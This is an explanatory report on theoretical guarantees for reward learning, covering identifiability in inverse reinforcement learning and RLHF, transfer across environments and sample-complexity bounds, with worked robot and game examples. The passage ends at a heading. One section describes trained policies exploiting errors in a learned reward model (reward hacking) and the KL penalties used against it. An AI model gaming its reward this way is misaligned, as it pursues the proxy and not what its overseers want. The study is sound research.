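# Convergence guarantees for reward learning: which methods provably recover a good reward

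## What is reward learning, and what would a guarantee have to say?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants from their behaviour or judgements and express it as a reward function, a rule that gives each step of a task a number, with higher numbers for better steps. A second algorithm then trains a machine to collect as much of that reward as possible. Engineers use reward learning when a task is too complex for anyone to write the rule by hand (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT, in which people choose between pairs of answers and the chatbot is trained to score well on a model of their choices. An older form, inverse reinforcement learning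 (IRL), infers the reward function from demonstrations.

In both forms, nobody observes the reward itself. The designer must assume some rule by which a reward would have produced the data, and the algorithm inverts that rule to infer a reward. Once the assumption is explicit, whether the inferred reward is good enough to act on is a mathematical question, and researchers have proved a fair number of theorems about it. These theorems establish different things, although the word "convergence" is used for all of them.

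### A robot and a tray of glasses

Most of the theory uses an idealised setting, the Markov decision process. For example, suppose a household robot has to move some glasses from a table to a cupboard. The task is always in one of four states: all the glasses are on the table, half are away, all are away, or they are smashed. The robot has two actions, rushing and taking care. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state for each state and action. Rushing finishes the job in one step nine times out of ten and otherwise smashes the glasses. Taking care when all the glasses are on the table moves half of them safely, and taking care again moves the rest. Once the glasses are all away or smashed, the state no longer changes.

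The true reward, written R(s, a, s') for a step from state s by action a to state s', is 10 for the step that puts the last glass away, −20 for a step that smashes glasses, and 0 otherwise. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less; here it is 0.8, which is steep but keeps the sums short. The return of a course of events (a trajectory) is the discounted total:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

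A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is its expected return. Always taking care gives an expected return of 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, while rushing at the table gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. Taking care is therefore optimal. A policy's regret is the true return it loses compared with the best policy, so rushing has a regret of 1. The optimal Q-value Q*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. At the table, it is 8 for taking care and 7 for rushing.

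A chatbot is a formally simpler case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. The answer does not determine the next prompt, so there are effectively no dynamics. The complete answer receives one undiscounted reward.

### What a demonstrator reveals

Suppose the robot's owner moves the glasses herself many times while the algorithm records what she does. To infer her reward from this behaviour, the algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward produces behaviour. The simplest assumption is that she is optimal, meaning that in every state she takes only actions with the highest Q*. But people make mistakes, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists two noisier models alongside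 optimality as standard in the field.

A Boltzmann-rational person picks actions with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b and β > 0 sets how reliably she picks the better one. With β = 1 the owner takes care at the table 73% of the time, since the two values differ by 1. As β grows she approaches optimality, and as it shrinks towards zero she approaches a coin flip. She slips more often where a slip is cheap.

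The maximum causal entropy (MCE) model changes what the person is maximising. She wants reward and also, to a degree α, unpredictability:

J_MCE(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ],

where H is the entropy of her choice, a measure of how evenly she spreads it over the actions. The solution has the same exponential form as before, with 1/α in the place of β and a "soft" Q-function in the place of Q*:

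Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s', b)/α) ].

The two models are easy to confuse. A Boltzmann-rational person values each action as though she would act perfectly from then on, whereas an MCE person allows for her own later randomness. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections, because she might miss one. The same effect appears in the glasses example. With α = 1 and the same rewards, an MCE owner takes care at the table only 62% of the time, because taking care leads to a second step at which a random choice can still smash something, while rushing leaves no later chance of a mistake.

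### What comparisons and ratings reveal

Demonstrations need a person who can do the task. Judging is often easier than doing, which is Lambert's explanation of why comparisons work as well as they do. The person sees two clips of the robot, or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. The standard model of the comparer is the Bradley–Terry model, which for two trajectories with returns G₁ and G₂ reads

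P(second preferred) = exp(β G₂) / ( exp(β G₁) + exp(β G₂) ).

The log-odds of preferring the second are thus β(G₂ − G₁), and most work on chatbots sets β to 1. Training a chatbot's reward model r minimises −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) over the collected pairs, where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert notes that both answers may be wrong, so the preferred one is not necessarily good.

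The robot's owner judges each clip by what happened in it, not by the policy that produced it. A clip of a successful rush has a return of 10 and a clip of careful work has a return of 8, so she prefers the rush in 88% of such comparisons. Only the clips with broken glass provide evidence against rushing.

Ratings attach a score to a single clip or answer, such as 1 to 5. Lambert reports that developers mostly train on relative rankings and use ratings as supplementary information, or to build pairs by matching a highly rated answer with a lower-rated one. Developers usually reduce even graded comparisons ("much better", "slightly better") to a binary choice when they train the reward model. Skalse and colleagues analyze the ideal version of a rating, in which the learner receives the exact return of every trajectory, which is much more precise than a five-point scale.

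### Training a policy on the learned reward

The learned reward now stands in for the true one. The direct course is to look for the policy with the highest expected learned reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard warning: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a KL penalty, a cost on moving the trained policy away from a reference policy π_ref, which is typically the chatbot as it stood before this stage of training:

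maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

and both averages run over answers drawn from π. Lambert derives the exact solution. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ).

The penalty's effect depends heavily on λ. Suppose the reference chatbot gives a certain bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 10 points above all the other answers, which tie. Without a penalty, the trained chatbot gives the bad answer every time. With λ = 1, the error multiplies the odds of that answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the chatbot gives it roughly 2% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the factor is e²⁰, and the chatbot gives the bad answer almost every time. The penalty therefore limits the damage from a given error only if it is large enough relative to the error, whose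 size nobody knows in advance. Some developers omit the penalty altogether. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as recent examples.

### The data as f, the task as g

To ask what a method can recover at best, Skalse and colleagues reduce it to two functions. Let R* be the true reward. The data source is a function f, and f(R*) is everything that unlimited data would reveal, for instance the owner's full policy or the exact probability of each of her preferences. A reasonable learner converges to some reward R' that fits, so that f(R') = f(R*). Nothing in the data favours one such R' over another. The task is a second function g, which takes a reward and returns whatever somebody wants from it, such as an optimal policy. The data suffice for the task if, for all rewards R' and R*,

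f(R') = f(R*) implies g(R') = g(R*).

This is a sensible standard. Every reward the learner could end up with must be as good as the true reward for the purpose at hand, but need not be identical to it.

Suppose an owner compares clips without ever making a mistake, so that f(R) is the ranking of trajectories by return. Under the true reward in the table, a successful rush (10) ranks above a careful finish (8), then an accident at the second step (−16), then an accident at the first (−20). A rival reward with a penalty of only 5 for smashed glass gives 10, 8, −4 and −5, which is the same ranking. But under the rival, rushing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, which is higher than the 8 for care. The two rewards have the same f but different g, so no amount of this kind of data can separate them. A reward with a penalty of 100 for smashed glass also gives the same ranking,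 but it is harmless because care remains optimal. The data source fails because the learner cannot tell the harmless rival from the harmful one.

It helps to describe such sets of rivals by the changes that turn one reward into another. Potential shaping picks a number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, and sets

R₂(s, a, s') = R₁(s, a, s') + γ Φ(s') − Φ(s).

If the halfway state has potential 5 and the others have potential 0, the first careful step earns 4 instead of 0 and the second earns 5 instead of 10. The careful route still returns 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 8. The added terms cancel except for the starting state's potential, so the optimal policies don't change.

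S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping its expectation:

E[ R₂(s, a, S') ] = E[ R₁(s, a, S') ] for every s and a,

with S' drawn from the transition dynamics. For example, a reward of 7 for rushing at the table, whatever becomes of the glasses, replaces 10 for success and −20 for an accident. Every policy keeps its expected return. But the new reward pays 7 for smashed glass, which is harmless only as long as the chance of an accident stays at one in ten. Several common kinds of data leave one or both of these changes undetermined, as theorems in later sections make precise.

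### What "converges" can mean

In 2025 Joar Skalse, who was first author on the f and g framework, published a research agenda for the theory of reward learning. One of its open questions is which methods for learning a goal are guaranteed to converge to a good one, and that question is the subject of this report. For example, would RLHF or IRL end with a good reward function if it ran forever? Skalse also asks how much data a method needs and, where the guarantee fails, which errors persist in the limit.

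Skalse gives two reasons for wanting proofs. First, he argues that reward maximisation is the only way to give a machine a goal that is not tied to what people already know how to do. A machine that imitates human chess players might come to play slightly better than they do, but it would not invent a new style of chess. If powerful systems will one day pursue rewards in open-ended settings, somebody should know whether the method that produced the reward was reliable. Second, he does not think experiments alone can establish this for very powerful systems. A theorem gives a quantitative bound and makes its assumptions explicit, so others can check them. They may find the assumptions false, and Skalse himself expects every model of human behaviour to be wrong to some extent. He also concedes that the agenda does not address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system really pursues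 the goal it was trained on.

A theorem that answers his question could make any of four claims. The weakest is that the data identify the reward, or identify it well enough for the task. This is the f and g condition, which concerns only unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues state that their results are of this kind and also assume a correct behavioural model.

A stronger guarantee covers an actual estimator with finite data: for any accuracy ε and any failure probability δ, there is a number of data points n after which the estimate is within ε of a compatible reward, with probability at least 1 − δ. That number is the sample complexity, and it can be impractically large even when identification holds. Suppose the owner now makes Bradley–Terry mistakes with β = 1, and consider again the two rewards that penalize smashed glass by 20 and by 5. How often she makes a mistake depends on how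 much worse one clip is than the other, so unlimited data separate the two rewards. But if every pair sets a careful clip against an accident at the first step, she picks the accident about once in 1.4 trillion comparisons under the first reward and once in 440,000 under the second. (InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, drew its comparisons from 33,000 prompts, by Lambert's account.) If the pairs instead set an early accident against a late one, she prefers the late one 98% of the time under the first reward and 73% under the second, so a few dozen answers would be enough to tell the rewards apart. Finite-data guarantees therefore depend heavily on which comparisons the data set contains.

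A third kind of guarantee, unlike the first two, concerns what the robot does. It bounds regret, so that max J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ ε, where π̂ is the policy trained on the learned reward and J is computed from the true reward. A small average error on the data does not ensure low regret, because training steers the policy towards whatever the learned reward overrates, and the data may contain few examples of it. Regret can also be zero when the learned reward is far from the true one, as with the reward that subtracts 100 for smashed glass. Bounding regret by how close the two rewards are requires a measure designed for that purpose, such as the STARC distance.

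The fourth claim is that the result holds even when the behavioural model is wrong. Skalse and Abate extend the framework to this case, in which the learner assumes f but a different function h generates the data. The learner then converges to a reward R' with f(R') = h(R*). Suppose the true penalty for smashed glass is 13, so that taking care at the table is worth 8 and rushing is worth 7.7. An MCE owner with α = 1 takes care only 46% of the time, because she allows for the chance that she will slip at the second step. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational infers from the 46% that rushing is the better action. The robot therefore rushes, even though the learner has unlimited data, fits them exactly and optimises without error.

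## What can unlimited demonstrations reveal about a reward?

Suppose the learner's behavioural model is correct and it can watch the owner forever, so it learns the exact probability of each of her actions in each state. Several reward functions will usually still fit her behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged this in 2000, in the first paper to set out IRL formally. Skalse and colleagues cite the best-known example, a reward of zero everywhere. Every action is optimal under that reward, so it fits whatever an optimal demonstrator does.

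The size of the set of compatible rewards depends on how the owner behaves. That size matters in some places where the robot might later use the reward, but not in others.

### Perfect demonstrators

We can rule out the zero reward by assuming that the owner's policy is what Skalse and colleagues call maximally supportive, meaning that it takes every optimal action, and only those, with positive probability. Any action she never takes must then be worse than those she does take, because under a zero reward every action is optimal and she would eventually try them all. The assumption may be false, since she may have two equally good actions and always pick the same one. The learner would then wrongly conclude that the other action is worse, but this error is mild because the robot loses an alternative without adopting a bad action. Skalse and Abate prove that under any other rule for choosing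 among optimal actions, the owner's policy does not even identify which policies are optimal.

With the assumption in place, Skalse and colleagues characterise the ambiguity exactly. The policy determines the reward up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations. A reward R₂ fits as well as R₁ if and only if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[ R₂(s, a, S') + γ Ψ(S') ] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

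with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Ψ is the value function of the new reward. One can therefore choose any values for the states, give each optimal action exactly the reward that makes those values correct, and give every other action anything smaller. The shortfall may be 0.001 or a million.

If the owner of the glasses always takes care, her behavior shows that rushing at the table has an expected reward below 8. If the learner somehow knows that the reward for success is 10, it can infer from 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × y < 8 that y, the reward for an accident, is below −10. The true value is −20, but −11 and −5,000 fit her behavior just as well.

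This does no harm if the robot learns an optimal policy for the same environment, because the same actions are optimal under all the compatible rewards. It can cause problems if the robot learns a suboptimal policy. Skalse and Abate show that, except in an environment with one state and two actions, some rewards have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. For example, if an owner always drinks coffee, the robot can't learn from her choices whether she prefers tea or water, which matters when the coffee runs out. Many reinforcement learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to find an optimal policy, so Skalse and colleagues think it prudent to preserve the whole ranking.

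### What mistakes add

An owner who makes mistakes reveals more. If she is Boltzmann-rational, then for any two actions a and b,

log P(a | s) − log P(b | s) = β ( Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b) ).

A learner that knows β can calculate how much worse each action is, not just that it is worse. With β = 1, an owner who takes care 73% of the time must value care at 1 more than rushing. Rushing is therefore worth 7, and if success is worth 10, an accident is worth −20.

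These gaps compare actions within a state, but no observation compares one state with another. The learner can therefore pick any value V(s) for each state, set Q(s, a) to V(s) minus the observed gap between a and the best action, and solve for the expected reward:

E[ R(s, a, S') ] = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(S') ].

Every choice of V gives a reward that fits the demonstrations. Two such rewards differ by potential shaping, with the difference between their value functions as the potential. The equation fixes only the reward's expectation over next states, so rewards that fit can also differ by S'-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only two ambiguities a Boltzmann-rational policy leaves in the reward. An MCE policy leaves the same ambiguities.

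Neither change affects how policies rank in the environment where the owner demonstrated. Skalse and Abate conclude that a learner with the right model converges to a reward at STARC distance zero from the true one, which is the best possible result in that environment. But this relies heavily on unlimited data. With β = 10, the owner would rush only about once in 22,000 choices at the table, so a realistic record might contain no rushing.

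### States that nobody visits

The theorems above assume that the learner has the owner's policy for every state, including states she never enters. In practice, it has only her trajectories. This makes little difference for a Boltzmann-rational or MCE owner, because she takes every action with positive probability and so eventually visits every state she can reach. Skalse and colleagues show that learning from her trajectories adds only one further ambiguity, in the rewards of transitions that can't be reached from any starting state.

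Perfect owners leave larger gaps. Suppose that after an accident one could either sweep up the shards or leave them. An owner who never breaks a glass never shows which she prefers, so the reward for leaving shards on the floor is almost free. It is not entirely free, because the smashed state must not become so attractive that rushing would have been worthwhile. If V is the learned value of that state and the other numbers stay as they were, the demonstrations require

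0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20 + 0.8 V) < 8,

or V < 12.5. A reward that pays the robot to leave the shards, up to a total of 12.5, is therefore consistent with perfect demonstrations. The general theorem has the same form: outside the visited states the reward can vary freely, provided that the steps leading out of them compensate for whatever lies beyond. A robot clumsier than its owner will enter those states, and the demonstrations give it no reliable guidance there.

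### Two rewards that come apart

The favourable result for noisy demonstrators also fails when the environment changes. A world with two states, A and B, shows how. In training, the action "move" switches the state and "stay" keeps it. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 for each step that begins in B. The table compares this reward with a rival reward.

| State and action | Leads to, in training | True reward | Rival reward | Leads to, after the swap |
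|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, move | B | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, stay | A | 0 | −0.9 | B |
| B, stay | B | 1 | 0 | A |
| B, move | A | 1 | −0.9 | B |

Under the true reward, the optimal policy is to go to B and stay there, which makes state B worth 10 and state A worth 9. At A, the optimal Q-values are 9 for moving and 8.1 for staying; at B, they are 10 for staying and 9.1 for moving. The better action's Q-value is 0.9 higher in both states, so a Boltzmann-rational owner with β = 1 picks it 71% of the time.

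Under the rival reward, both states are worth 0, since an agent can always avoid the penalty. The better action is again worth 0.9 more than the other, and the owner again picks it 71% of the time. An MCE owner with α = 1 also behaves identically under the two rewards. The rival is the true reward after potential shaping, with a potential of 9 at A and 10 at B, and no number of demonstrations in this world can distinguish the two.

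Now suppose the two actions swap effects, so that "move" keeps the state and "stay" switches it. An agent that starts in A and follows the rival reward always chooses "move", because "move" carries no penalty there and "stay" carries a penalty of 0.9. It remains in A and earns a true return of 0. It could have earned 0.9 × 10 = 9 by switching to B immediately and remaining there.

The learner could also have recorded the training data as a reward of −0.9 for every step that ends in A and 0 for every step that ends in B. This reward agrees with the rival on all four steps that can occur in training, but after the swap it sends the agent to B and causes no loss. Potential shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics when the reward function can depend on the next state. The harm comes from steps that were impossible in training and become possible later, such as choosing "move" in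 A and remaining there. The two records assign these steps different rewards, and the demonstrations contain no evidence about which is right.

### How small a change can be

One might hope that trouble needs a change as drastic as swapped controls. Skalse and colleagues prove a theorem that rules this out as a general guarantee. Let τ₁ be the training dynamics, τ₂ the deployment dynamics, and L(s, a) any list of numbers at all. Then some reward R₂, which S'-redistribution under τ₁ produces from the true one, satisfies

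E[ R₂(s, a, S') ] = L(s, a), with S' drawn from τ₂,

for every state and action at which τ₁ and τ₂ differ. A learner whose data cannot detect S'-redistribution may therefore converge to a reward whose expected value at those points is anything whatever. That covers perfect, Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators alike.

In the proof, the unknowns for a given state and action are the rewards for each possible next state. They must satisfy two linear equations, one for the training average and one for the deployment average. The coefficients are two different probability distributions. Since each sums to 1, neither is a multiple of the other, so the equations always have a solution.

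In the glasses example, a learned reward of 5 for success and 25 for an accident gives rushing an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7, the same as the true reward, so it fits the same demonstrations. Suppose the robot then moves to a house with a slippery floor, where one rush in five ends in an accident. Under the learned reward, rushing now averages 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9, more than the 8 for taking care, even though its true average has fallen to 4.

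Skalse and Abate strengthen the theorem by showing that after any change in the dynamics, even in a single state, two rewards compatible with the training data can be a STARC distance of 1 apart, the largest possible. Changing the discount factor has the same effect in any environment where actions affect what happens next, because potential shaping cancels only at the discount factor it was built for. In the two-state world, for example, a potential of 100 on state A cancels at a discount factor of 0.9. If the discount factor falls to 0.8, an uncancelled bonus of 0.1 × 100 = 10 remains for each arrival in A, which outweighs the true reward of 1 for being in B.

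These results concern the worst reward that fits the demonstrations, which a particular algorithm may never choose. If the accident rate rises only from 10% to 10.1%, a reward that overvalues rushing at 9 has to assign −193 to success and 1,807 to an accident. A learner restricted to rewards between −20 and 10 would exclude it, and the small rise could then shift the expected reward of rushing by at most 0.001 × 30 = 0.03. But the demonstrations do not supply such a limit, so the designer has to choose one that the owner's true reward satisfies.

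The transfer theorem also requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If the reward can depend only on the state and action, S'-redistribution cannot alter it and the theorem no longer applies. This restriction does not guarantee transfer, since both rewards in the two-state table satisfy it and the swap still ruined the policy. Skalse and colleagues explain that in a deterministic environment each action fixes the next state, so a reward on the state and action can still incorporate any potential on the next state. The restriction therefore rules out S'-redistribution but still allows potential shaping, which can change the optimal policy when the dynamics change.

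### Watching the owner in more than one environment

A learner can use a change of environment to tell two rewards apart if they lead to different behavior after the change. After the swap, an owner with the true reward chooses "stay" in A 71% of the time, whereas an owner with the rival reward would choose "move" 71% of the time. Skalse and colleagues credit Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021) with observing that data from several tasks reduce the ambiguity. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues assume an MCE demonstrator and a reward that depends only on the state and action.

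Under those assumptions, one can write down what two environments leave open. A rival must differ from the true reward by a shaping term in the first environment, with some potential Φ, and by a shaping term in the second, with some potential Ψ. Since it is one and the same rival, the two terms must agree:

γ E₁[ Φ(S') ] − Φ(s) = γ E₂[ Ψ(S') ] − Ψ(s) for every s and a,

where E₁ and E₂ average over next states in the two environments. In the two-state world with and without the swap, this gives four equations for four unknowns, and the only solutions have Φ(A) = Φ(B). The two sets of demonstrations therefore determine the reward up to a constant added to every step. Such a constant raises every policy's return equally when the process never ends.

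Whether a pair of environments suffices therefore depends on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent equations it contains. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) mentions Rolland and colleagues (2022) among those who noticed such a rank condition. Observing someone at two different discount factors can also suffice. In the two-state world, observing the owner once at 0.9 and once at 0.8, with the reward unchanged, again leaves only a constant undetermined. It is less clear how a designer would arrange this, since changing a person's patience is harder than rebuilding a room.

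Some collections of environments are never enough to identify the reward. Suppose the owner works in two buildings with no way from one to the other. Adding 5 to every reward in the first building changes none of her choices, however the furniture is arranged. If the robot can later travel between the buildings, it may go to the wrong one.

When two environments are nearly identical, a reward can be identifiable in principle but hard to distinguish from a rival using real data. Suppose that in the second environment "move" works only 90% of the time and "stay" is unchanged. The equations still determine the reward up to a constant, so it is identifiable. Yet in that environment a Boltzmann-rational owner with the true reward picks the better action 70.9% of the time, while the rival reward predicts 71.1%. It takes about 50,000 observed choices for this difference to equal even one standard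 error. A pass-or-fail condition on a matrix is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward learned from real data will transfer.

A guarantee of approximate recovery would be more useful, but it needs its own conditions. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) note that their 2024 guarantee for recovering reward parameters required demonstrations that cover the states uniformly. Their new result drops this requirement for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and its error bound shrinks faster as the number of demonstrations grows. But their measure of error weights each direction in which the parameters could be wrong by how strongly it affects the fit to the owner's behaviour. A direction with no effect on her behaviour has no weight, so the measured error can be tiny even when the estimate is far off in that direction, which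 may matter in a new environment.

### Fixing part of the reward in advance

Economists independently encountered the same problem when estimating what people value from sequences of choices, using dynamic discrete choice models. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard version of these models coincides with the MCE model at α = 1, because random shocks to each option's value produce the same choice probabilities as a taste for unpredictability. The usual remedy in economics, from Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002), is to choose one action in each state, the anchor, whose reward is known. In a well-known application to bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the analyst specifies its cost by hand.

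With an anchor in every state, known dynamics and a known discount factor, the owner's policy determines all the other rewards. Kang's proof gives the procedure. If a_s is the anchor in state s and its reward is 0, the soft value of the state satisfies

V(s) = γ E[ V(S') | s, a_s ] − log P(a_s | s).

V is the only unknown in this equation, and because γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. The ratios of the action probabilities then give the Q-value of every other action. Subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from each Q-value gives that action's reward.

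Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is fair if the aim is to explain behaviour in one environment, but misleading if the reward has to work in another. If an analyst of the two-state world sets the reward to 0 for moving in A and for staying in B, the equation gives both states a value of 3.4, and the procedure returns the rival reward that failed after the swap. If the analyst instead enters the correct 1 for staying in B, the values become 12.4 and 13.4, and the procedure recovers the true reward. For transfer, the anchor is therefore a factual claim about the owner that the analyst cannot test from her choices in the original environment.

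Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. This is true in the two-state world, where the assumption rules out the rival, which treats the two actions differently, and so determines the reward up to a constant. Kang gives the general condition: the only potentials whose expected next value is the same for every action must be constants. The condition fails whenever the owner cares about something she cannot control. For example, if her actions never affect the weather, we cannot learn from them how much she likes sunshine.

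Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to separate the reward from the potential. It trains a classifier to distinguish the owner's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the owner's. The classifier's score has the form g(s) + γ h(s') − h(s), where g is meant to be the reward that transfers and h the potential. When the classifier can no longer tell the two sets of steps apart, its score equals the logarithm of the owner's action probability, so it contains no information beyond her policy. In the two-state world, these scores are −0.34 for the better action and −1.24 for the worse one. The only split that fits them puts g at B exactly 1 above g at A, which is correct. But Kang shows that the ambiguity returns unless four conditions all hold: the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic,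 the states are sufficiently connected and well covered, and training actually reaches the equilibrium.

### When the environment is another player

In a game, each player's environment includes the other player's policy. Bergerault and colleagues study Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it with the MCE kind of randomness. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward in order to plan against it. They require only that the learned reward preserve strategic behaviour, not that it be exact. The leader's best plan against a follower with that reward should be nearly best against the real follower. Even this can be impossible if the leader has only ever used one policy, however many responses it observes.

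Their proof uses two games with two actions for each player. Wildlife protection, the setting of one of their experiments, can illustrate it. Each day a ranger patrols the north or the south, and a poacher hunts or stays at home. Let q be the share of days on which the ranger patrols the north. In one game, the poacher fears northern patrols, and the advantage of staying at home is q − ½. In the other, the poacher fears southern patrols, and the advantage is ½ − q. The ranger usually patrols the north on half of all days, so the advantage is zero in both games. Both poachers then stay at home half the time, and even unlimited records of their behaviour can't tell them apart.

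The best plan against one poacher is the worst against the other. Suppose each poacher multiplies these advantages by 10 before making a softmax choice. Patrolling only the north then keeps the first poacher at home on 99.3% of days and the second on 0.7%, and patrolling only the south does the reverse. The two probabilities of staying at home add up to 1 under any plan, so for at least one poacher, that probability is at least 49 percentage points lower than under the best plan against that poacher. Bergerault and colleagues construct such a pair for every fixed leader policy.

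One fixed policy shows the poacher's preference at a single value of q, but not how the preference changes with q. A few weeks of mostly northern patrols would resolve this ambiguity, just as a second environment did for the two-state world. Bergerault and colleagues therefore have the leader choose a series of varied policies to draw out informative responses. Varying the policy matters more in games than varying the environment did in the earlier examples. A robot may stay in the environment where it learned its reward, but a leader who changes policy because of what it has learned also changes the follower's environment.

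## How many demonstrations does a guarantee need?

A learner with a finite record has to estimate both the owner's policy and how the environment responds to each action, including actions the owner never takes. Some of the best-known bounds in IRL take the owner's policy as given and count only the data about the environment. The amount of data needed also depends on whether the goal is to recover a policy as good as the owner's, the whole feasible reward set, or one particular reward.

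### A policy as good as the owner's

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the ambiguity of the reward by not trying to recover it. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features,

R*(s) = w₁ φ₁(s) + … + w_k φ_k(s),

where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute weights sum to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of the features. The return is then J(π) = w · μ(π), so for an owner with policy π_E,

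|J(π) − J(π_E)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ(π_E))| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because w has length at most 1. If the robot's feature expectations are within ε of the owner's, its return is within ε of hers for any such w. If she is optimal, the robot's regret is therefore at most ε.

In the glasses example, let one feature record finishing the job and the other an accident. Always taking care has feature expectations (0.8, 0), and rushing has (0.9, 0.1). Suppose the owner takes care on four days in five and rushes on the fifth. Her feature expectations are (0.82, 0.02) and her return is 7.8. The simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms runs as follows:

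1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Guess a reward whose weights are the owner's feature expectations minus the robot's.
3. Find the optimal policy for that guess.
4. Mix this policy with the earlier ones, in the proportion that brings the robot's feature expectations closest to the owner's. (The robot picks one policy at random at the start of each day and keeps to it.)
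5. Stop if the remaining distance is at most ε, and otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose the robot starts by moving the first half of the glasses carefully and then rushing, which gives (0.72, 0.08). The first guess at the reward gives 0.10 for finishing and deducts 0.06 for an accident, so the optimal policy is to rush. The best mixture of these two policies still breaks too much glass, so the second guess deducts nine times as much for an accident as it gives for finishing, and the optimal policy is to take care. With this policy in the mixture, the robot takes care throughout on 75% of days and its return is 7.58. The third guess deducts only a seventh as much for an accident as it gives for finishing. None of these guesses is close to the true reward, which deducts twice as much as it gives. They are used only to find policies worth adding to the mixture, and Abbeel and Ng don't claim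 that the weights are right.

They prove that the number of rounds grows no faster than k/((1−γ)²ε²), up to a logarithm. For a result within ε of the owner's return with probability 1 − δ, it suffices to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. This can be far more than a particular problem requires. To meet the condition on the weights, divide the rewards in the glasses example by 30. A loss of at most 0.3 in the original units then means ε = 0.01, and the formula asks for 4.4 million demonstrations at 95% confidence. Yet a direct calculation from the spread of the owner's daily returns shows that about 700 days are enough to estimate her average to within 0.3.

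Abbeel and Ng's experiments also needed little data. On a 128 by 128 grid with 64 regions as features, a few demonstrations brought the robot close to the expert's performance, far fewer than methods that copied actions directly needed. In a driving simulator, two minutes of demonstrated driving were enough to reproduce each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many other cars as possible.

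That style shows the main weakness of feature matching, which is that the robot does almost as well as the demonstrator and also almost as badly. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove the upper limit by treating the problem as a zero-sum game. The robot picks a mixture of policies ψ, an opponent picks the weights, and the value of the game is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of w · (μ(ψ) − μ(π_E)).

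The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, so the designer has to know whether more of each feature is good or bad. The value v* is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the owner, and the order of play does not matter in such a game. The algorithm starts with equal weights and repeatedly finds the optimal policy for the current weights. After each round, it shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the owner. The final mixture ψ gives every round's policy equal probability and satisfies J(ψ) ≥ J(π_E) + v* − ε with high probability. The number of rounds and demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of k.

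If an owner always moves the first half carefully and then rushes, for a return of 5.6, feature matching reproduces this behavior. If the designer specifies that finishing is good and accidents are bad, the game-playing method leads the robot to take care throughout, which finishes more jobs and breaks less glass. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, a deliberately bad driver had 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method matched that rate, while the game-playing method had no collisions.

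However, the improvement comes from the designer's knowledge, since the game-playing algorithm again drove at medium speed without collisions when it had no demonstrations. If the designer isn't sure of a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. When every feature has its negative, v* is zero and the robot goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

### The whole feasible set

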